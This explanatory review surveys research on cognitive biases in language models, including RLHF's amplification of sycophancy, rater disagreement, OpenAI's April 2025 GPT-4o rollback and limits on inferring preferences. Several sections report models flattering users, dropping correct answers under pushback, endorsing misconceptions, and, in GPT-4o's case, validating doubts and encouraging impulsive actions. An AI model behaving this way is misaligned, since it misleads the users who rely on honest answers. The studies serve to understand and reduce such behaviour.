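*Instructed to Bias* (2024), an earlier paper by Itzhak, Stanovsky, Rosenfeld and Belinkov, made that comparison. As Itzhak and colleagues describe it, models fine-tuned on instructions often had stronger biases than the pretrained models they came from, including some that the pretrained models did not show at all. Their own scores for the developers' original models are similar in part:

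| Test | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Five of the six scores before fine-tuning were close to zero. Fine-tuning moved T5 towards the human bias on all three tests, but OLMo on only one.

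Itzhak and colleagues reconcile this with their main result by distinguishing latent bias from observed bias. They propose that pretraining gives the model a latent tendency, which fine-tuning brings out in its answers. Latent bias is a hypothesis, since the researchers never measured it separately from the answers. A pretrained model might score near zero for a simpler reason, which is that it cannot yet handle multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, OLMo answered 28.6% of the MMLU questions correctly and T5 answered 23.0%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A model at this level will answer control and treatment prompts almost at random, and random answers average out to no bias. It could therefore have the bias before fine-tuning and still score low, so a rise afterwards does not establish that the fine-tuning data contained the bias.

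*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) presents the clearest case for fine-tuning as a source of bias. It examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction even when acting would do more good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's four experiments. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. They were also more altruistic than people in nine further problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

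The models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (2025) gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate runs into serious trouble. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Someone with an omission bias says "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, because staying on the call is the inaction in both. Someone who tends to answer "no" may say it both times, which means staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second. On average, people's choices differed by 4.6 percentage points depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for an option. 404 Media reports gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

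Both tendencies persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In the last experiment they compared the chat version of Llama 3.1, the pretrained version, and Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The chat version had both biases, and the other two had neither. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases.

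Centaur makes the comparison more informative, since the pretrained model might have lacked the bias only because it had not learned to answer such questions. Centaur had learned to respond to experimental questions as people do, and it did not acquire an exaggerated preference for "no". Imitating human choices and training a chatbot to satisfy its users therefore had different effects on the same pretrained model. The comparison does not show which part of chatbot training caused the difference. Llama's developers used both demonstrations and human preferences between responses, and the model also learned to decline harmful requests, which could encourage both caution and answering "no". The evidence also comes from a single family of models.

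### What a "no" consists of

Another study suggests that the tendency to answer "no" is not copied from people. People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and the text that models learn from presumably reflects this, at least in part. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same tendency in five models and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether that meant agreement or disagreement. In English, changing the options from A and B to "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

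Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials in total. A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or choosing whichever option comes last on the page. To separate the word from its position, Huang asked every question in two forms ("approve" and "oppose") and printed the options in both orders. Write dY for the model's pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and dN for the same pull when "no" comes first, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

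word effect = (dY + dN)/2

position effect = (dY − dN)/2

For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, dY was −0.91, so it said "no" almost regardless of the question. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies that the bias towards "no" weakened to −0.49 when "no" came first. In another test, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 then had no clear preference for rejecting or affirming the proposal, so its apparent negative moral attitude was a preference for a particular word and answer position.

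Other models had the reverse problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, appeared nearly unbiased with "yes" and "no" (−0.08) when it answered without reasoning first. With neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, and this bias persisted with other sets of labels. Sonnet 5, which is later than Sonnet 4.5, also leaned towards affirming. Asking models to reason changed these effects but did not generally remove them.

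Huang did not vary the training of any model, so the study cannot identify the source of these leanings. However, two models from one developer probably share much of their pretraining text, and a general human habit in that text would bias both in the same direction. When a leaning changes from one version to the next, differences in later training are a more likely cause. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions fits this explanation, but developers do not disclose enough about their training to confirm it.

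The format of the question also contributes. When Huang had the models give their decisions in free text and another model classify them, the results agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of each option (median correlation 0.87). A model's position on a dilemma can thus be fairly stable even if it gives contradictory answers to yes-or-no questions about it.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

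If a bias enters a model through human text, a model that never reads any should not have it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, put a version of this to the test. They trained a small language model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations produced by a program. The equations resemble the calculations a rational agent would make to value a gamble:

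30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93

The researchers then froze the model's weights and gave it gambles written in this form. They recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model, for each of the two gambles and for the difference between them. They fitted a logistic regression that used these numbers to predict how often people chose each gamble. They used several existing datasets, and the larger one for gambles covers about 13,000 choice problems.

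A regression with hundreds of inputs can fit chance patterns in the data, so the most reliable results are those for problems that the researchers held out:

| Source of the predictions | Variance explained in held-out choices between gambles |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic model, corrupted answers | 38.5% |
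| Same model without training | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the gambles as text | 54.0% |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 62.3% |

Learning correct arithmetic made a large difference. Embeddings from the arithmetic model did slightly better than those from Llama 3 70B, a model several thousand times larger and trained on an enormous amount of human writing. They did almost as well as a network trained directly on human choices. On an easier test, where models were fitted to the same problems with none held out, prospect theory explained 51.5% of the variance and the arithmetic model explained 70.8%.

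The embeddings also had some of the distortions that prospect theory attributes to people. The theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. For people choosing between gains, an influential estimate is γ = 0.61. At that value, a rise in probability from 45% to 55% adds only 0.05 to the weight, while a rise from 90% to 100% adds 0.29. Zhu and colleagues compressed the embeddings of probabilities to a single dimension and found that γ = 0.58 fitted them best. The match was looser for loss aversion, since losses weighed 1.4 times as much as gains in the embeddings but weigh about 2.25 times as much in the usual estimate for people.

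These distortions were clearest in the model trained on realistic numbers. The researchers sampled probabilities in proportion to how often English phrases express them, and amounts in proportion to how often they occur among debits from British bank accounts. Most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a model with limited capacity may learn to distinguish them more finely than probabilities near one half, which would produce a curve like the human one. However, the realistic numbers improved predictions of choices by only about one percentage point.

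The experiment shows that a model trained to calculate expected values develops internal representations from which human choices are easy to predict. It does not show that training on arithmetic makes a model biased, because the choices between gambles came from a regression that the researchers fitted to human choices. Human behaviour also influenced the realistic frequencies. The result still bears on whether language models inherit their biases from human data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of these biases may come from the task, the architecture and the way the models handle numbers. People and models may make similar errors because both approximate the same calculation.

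Zhu and colleagues also asked Llama 3 to choose between gambles described in words. Its answers explained only 14.2% of the variance in human choices, while a regression on its embeddings of the same descriptions, fitted to all the problems, explained 66.2%. A model can therefore contain information that predicts human choices without that information determining its answers.

### Outplaying the players in the data

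A model can show human-like patterns without training on human text, and it can also lose human errors when it learns only from humans. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained language models to play chess by predicting the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

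At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues prove a simplified version of this result. A model that fits its data perfectly and samples from its probabilities behaves as if a player drawn at random from the data made each decision. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. If the model instead chooses the most probable move, it works like a majority vote, which can do better than any single voter.

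Whether it does depends on how the voters' errors are distributed. Suppose that 80% of chess positions are ordinary, and in these each player finds the best move 60% of the time, independently of the others. The remaining 20% contain a trap, and the same tempting mistake attracts 60% of players. To keep the sums simple, there are only two moves to choose from in each position:

| Positions | One player is right | A vote of 101 players is right |
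|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 60% | 98% |
| With a trap (20%) | 40% | 2% |
| All | 56% | 79% |

The vote cancels the independent errors and improves overall accuracy, but in positions with a trap it makes a common mistake nearly universal. Larger votes move accuracy closer to 0% in those positions and closer to 100% in the others, so more data from the same players would not bring overall accuracy above 80%.

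The third chess model may have reached this kind of limit. It learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data varied less than those in the data for the weaker players, at least in positions common enough to count. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes additional random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Stronger players may tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The researchers did not test this by varying the diversity of moves while holding skill constant.

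Even for the first two models, the gains came mainly from a few positions in which low temperature avoided a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

Like the trap, cognitive biases push many people in the same direction. A model that matched the students' proportions in the disease problem and sampled its two answers independently would give both majority answers, which contradict each other, 56% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it would do so every time.

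## Ratings and clicks as training signals

The chess models learned by imitation, so the moves they sampled followed the frequencies in the game records, and only a low temperature made them favour the most common move. When developers train on ratings, they instead turn people's judgements into a score and train the model to raise it, so a slight preference in the judgements can become a strong tendency in the output.

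### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn people's ratings into a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI presented an early version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT. RLHF normally starts with a language model already trained on demonstrations. The model writes several responses to a prompt, people compare them, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons.

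The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually relate scores to people's choices through the logistic choice rule, with scores in place of values and the constant b set to 1. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to lower −log P, where P is the probability the rule assigns to the response the person chose. This loss is 0.69 if both responses have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the comparisons can't be used to tell whether either response was good. One network scores the responses to all prompts, so a pattern that helps it predict choices between recipes can also affect its scores for legal advice.

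Developers then train the language model against these scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that this training tries to maximise as:

average score − (1/β) × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A larger β makes moving away cheaper and so puts more pressure on the model to score highly. If training worked perfectly, each response y would end up with this probability:

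new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(β × score of y)/Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest.

### How a slight preference grows

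Suppose that a model gives long and short answers equally often, that the two kinds are equally good, and that raters choose the long answer 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will score long answers higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Perfect training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.20β), with these results:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
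| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model gives long answers as often as raters prefer them. At β = 20, it gives almost only long answers, even though raters still prefer them only slightly. Variation in quality would not weaken this effect if quality varied in the same way among long and short answers and the reward model simply added a length bonus to its quality score.

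Best-of-N sampling can be even more sensitive. If the answers differ only in length, it returns a long one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% with N = 4. The result would be the same even if raters preferred long answers only 51% of the time, because the method uses only the order of the scores. When answers also differ in quality, length determines fewer of the selections and the share of long answers grows more slowly.

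Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when responses with the trait have a higher average value of exp(β × score) than responses without it. The size of the change also depends on how often the original model showed the trait. If 1% of its answers were long, training at β = 10 would raise that share to 7%, compared with a rise from 50% to 88% in the example. If a model rarely agrees with a false belief before this training, there is therefore less agreement to amplify.

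More pressure can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model corrects the user half the time and agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Most agreeing answers score 0, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 3. Corrections have the higher average score, and at β = 1 the share of agreeing answers falls to 42%. At β = 2 it rises to 74%, because the model now gives the charming answers most often. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring responses can have this effect, so results from light training may be a poor guide to the effects of heavier training.

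### How far raters agree

The 55% in the length example could come from a mild preference that all raters have or from a split between them. Studies of agreement help to tell these apart, but they measure it in different ways. The simplest measure is how often two people give the same answer. Two people who toss coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

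κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe)

Here po is the observed rate of agreement and pe is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and two raters agree on 75% of pairs, κ is 0.5. Kappa can mislead when almost all the answers are the same. In a check described in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, which is also the rate expected by chance, so κ was 0.

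Raw agreement is around 80% in several recent datasets. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method of generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% that the paper cites for comparison. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. A double-blind check of 5% of them, about 67 pairs, found agreement of around 80%.

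Agreement is lower in two datasets of everyday requests for which researchers kept every judgement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10,000 response pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each MultiPref pair, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference.

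Nvidia's published datasets show much higher agreement because the company selects which judgements to keep. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for the initial helpfulness ratings, which rose to 0.706 after the team kept the three most similar of up to five ratings and reviewed the annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.843 for a later set of direct comparisons, after the team kept the three most similar judgements and removed pairs on which those three differed widely. Dropping ties raised the figure to 0.878.

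Keeping only the most similar judgements raises agreement even when the judgements are random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three of them always make the same choice, so the three most similar judgements agree perfectly. A scale with more options weakens the effect but does not remove it. High agreement after filtering is therefore weak evidence that people agreed beforehand.

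People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had originally called their preference slight. A person who picks their favourite response 80% of the time and errs at random otherwise would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small and the comparisons concerned answers that draw on a user's history, but the result suggests that decision noise could explain much of the disagreement between raters.

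Zhang and colleagues see less noise in their data. They examined by hand pairs of responses that divided raters, and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. They judged that differences in length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 examples, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. However, they inferred the reasons from the text and agreed only moderately on them (κ of about 0.59). Raters with no settled view on length would also disagree about responses of different lengths, and only having the same raters judge the same pairs again could reveal this.

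A reward model's scores do not reliably reflect such divisions. In one test, Zhang and colleagues combined the raters' labels by majority vote and trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The model's scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.22 points when they were divided. Pooling ratings from people with different tastes produces a single ranking, much like a Borda count, a voting method that scores options by how many others they beat. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, and these were better at identifying the divided pairs.

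### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

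"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these features. It was correct for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen, roughly as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

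No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. These are correlations, and a feature that GPT-4 labelled badly or that the list left out could account for part of the pattern.

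A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, Sharma and colleagues made 4,096 attempts at a response that agreed with the misconception and selected a persuasive one. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred this response to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model still preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so persuasive writing and limited knowledge explain their mistakes better than a wish to hear their own views repeated.

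Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three forms measured, including repeating users' mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the tendencies to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work the user liked both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings cannot be its only source.

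Later work has narrowed the claim that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users' claims and whether the claims were valid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied it to three preference datasets:

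| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In hh-rlhf, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from different models, the gap was smaller for the valid factual claims (14.2 points) than for the invalid claims (23.4 points). In Community Alignment, raters leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral claims (−2.3 points). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes that dataset, which comes from 3,603 people in five countries. The researchers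 asked them to discuss something related to their values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak. But among the hh-rlhf pairs that differ in agreement, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, a stronger preference than the 55% in the length example. If the reward model learned this as a general rule, optimisation could amplify it. The effect on a real model depends on how well its reward model distinguishes valid from invalid claims and how strongly it rewards accuracy.

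### Confident wording

Raters can also miss errors because of the way a response is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check model outputs for ten kinds of error while a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The first experiment covered 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source text did.

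For the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made five models write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 outputs for errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves and used their own judgements as an estimate of the true error rate. After they excluded refusals, the rates of factual error were:

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
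|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers' sample has only about 60 outputs per style, so it is uncertain how the true error rate differs between styles. The gap between the two groups is much clearer. The researchers may have been stricter than an independent expert would be, and they do not claim that their judgements were free of bias.

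Crowdworkers also let a general impression affect their judgement of facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, but better answers may simply sound more assured. At a given quality rating, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The models also differ in many other ways, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

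### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

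OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In its longer account, OpenAI says that it combines several reward signals in training and gives each a weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

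A hypothetical example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so further training makes flattery more common, even though users' opinion of it has not changed. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

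OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they can have the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

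These accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, which describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same. The case fits the theory of amplification but does not establish how much of the change came from user feedback. In response, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and be prepared to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results are good.

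### What people click and what they say they want

A thumbs-up is at least a deliberate judgement. Social media platforms rely mainly on behaviour such as replies, reposts and viewing time, and people may do these things without deciding that they want more of the same. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far such behaviour differs from deliberate judgement on Twitter (now X). In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

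The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported its tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

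Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) than the most recent tweets did. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm increases engagement, as people spend more time on the platform with it than with tweets in chronological order.

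Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person had said they wanted them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, mainly because they included fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wishes can thus reinforce a reader's political bias. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets one by one differs from scrolling through a feed.

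*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which users have two conflicting sets of preferences, one that drives their choices in the moment and one that they hold on reflection. The platform aims to serve the reflective preferences but observes only engagement.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. A user opens an app to read one item worth 5 units to them, and every further item wastes time worth 1 unit more than the item itself. After each item, the user continues on impulse with probability p, which gives p/(1 − p) further items on average:

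| Chance of continuing (p) | Average items viewed | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

As the app becomes harder to stop using, engagement rises fivefold while the value of the visit falls below zero. A user who thinks ahead will then stop opening the app, and engagement drops suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their fuller model, where engagement rises steadily until users quit "cold turkey". Engagement can also rise because the content is better. If each further item had a net value of +1, ten items would make the visit worth 14, and the viewing record would look the same.

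The model shows that two sets of preferences can produce a gap like the one on Twitter, but not that they caused it. Another possible explanation is that people say they want less political anger because that seems the respectable answer. In that case, their clicks would be a better guide to what they want than their survey answers.

### Error, disagreement or a different question

The same ratings can have different causes. If raters prefer the longer answer 55% of the time, their tastes may be split, or they may all share a weak preference for length. Some raters may also be taking a shortcut. If ten raters in a hundred always pick the longer answer to save effort and the other ninety choose at random, the longer answer wins 10 + 45 = 55 times on average. The reward model is trained on the same proportion in each case, but the developer should tailor answers to each user if tastes are split,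 and should keep training from reproducing the error if raters took a shortcut.

Raters may also have answered a different question from the one developers care about. Hosking and colleagues asked the people rating overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each response. Someone who gave a high rating to a pleasant but inaccurate summary may have answered that question correctly, in which case the mistake is treating the rating as a measure of accuracy.

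More observations of the same kind do not resolve this. Repeated judgements can separate noise from stable differences. Asking raters to check the facts can reveal whether they would change their minds, but even if they do, the first rating could have been either a mistake or a judgement of something other than accuracy. Asking raters to explain their ratings also has limits, as Hosking and colleagues doubt that such introspection fully reveals a rater's biases.

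### Instructions, expert raters and written principles

Many researchers see these problems as reasons to collect better data. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators could reduce the biases they found, and their results give some support for clearer instructions. Annotators who had to check responses against a list of specific errors gave overall ratings that tracked almost every kind of error more closely than other annotators' ratings did. But even though their instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, they reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

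Instructions can also go to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-N sampling then produced less sycophantic responses than with the unmodified reward model, but much room for improvement remained. On the hardest misconceptions, when a model told to be sycophantic generated 4,096 responses, the one chosen by the unmodified reward model was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical reward model that always ranked truthful responses highest.

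The case for expert raters draws on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to scientific questions and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether they prefer the better response, compared with 70.1% for the best model in the benchmark's original results. The dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the gain cannot be credited to expertise alone.

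Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.890, again after the team kept the three most similar judgements and removed pairs with wide disagreement. It was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general tasks. Only the general tasks did not require raters with special qualifications, so those qualifications explain little of the high agreement. In MultiPref, domain experts made half the judgements, and agreement without filtering was still low.

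Written principles make judgements more consistent, especially when a language model applies them. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. Consistent judges can still share a bias, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. The wording of the principles can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against scoring guides that emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with guides that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with guides that played them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

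Some comparisons have no clear answer, even with careful guidance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, combined human judgements with those of a language model that was shown similar, already verified examples. Together they matched the researchers' verified labels more often than people or models did alone. Even so, the researchers kept finding pairs in which trained annotators could not confidently pick the better response, and they concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

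## Mathematical limits on inferring what people want

Expert raters and clearer instructions improve the record of what people choose. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even a perfect record would not, on its own, rule out any account of what a person wants. Their proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and so can predict every choice.

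### Policies, reward functions and planners

Researchers call the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe it with three terms. A policy, π, is a rule that states what the agent does in each situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how good it is for the agent. A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would produce the policy with the highest total reward, while a human planner includes impatience, forgetfulness and every other bias. The three are related by

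p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R, but does not know the planner p. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every π and every R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

The proof is very short, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. The problem is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that they add up to 10. Either number could be anything, and you can work out one only by assuming a value for the other.

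Milder forms of ambiguity were already known. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so not knowing their scale is harmless. If the observer knows that the agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. When the planner is unknown, more environments do not help, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit the behaviour in those too.

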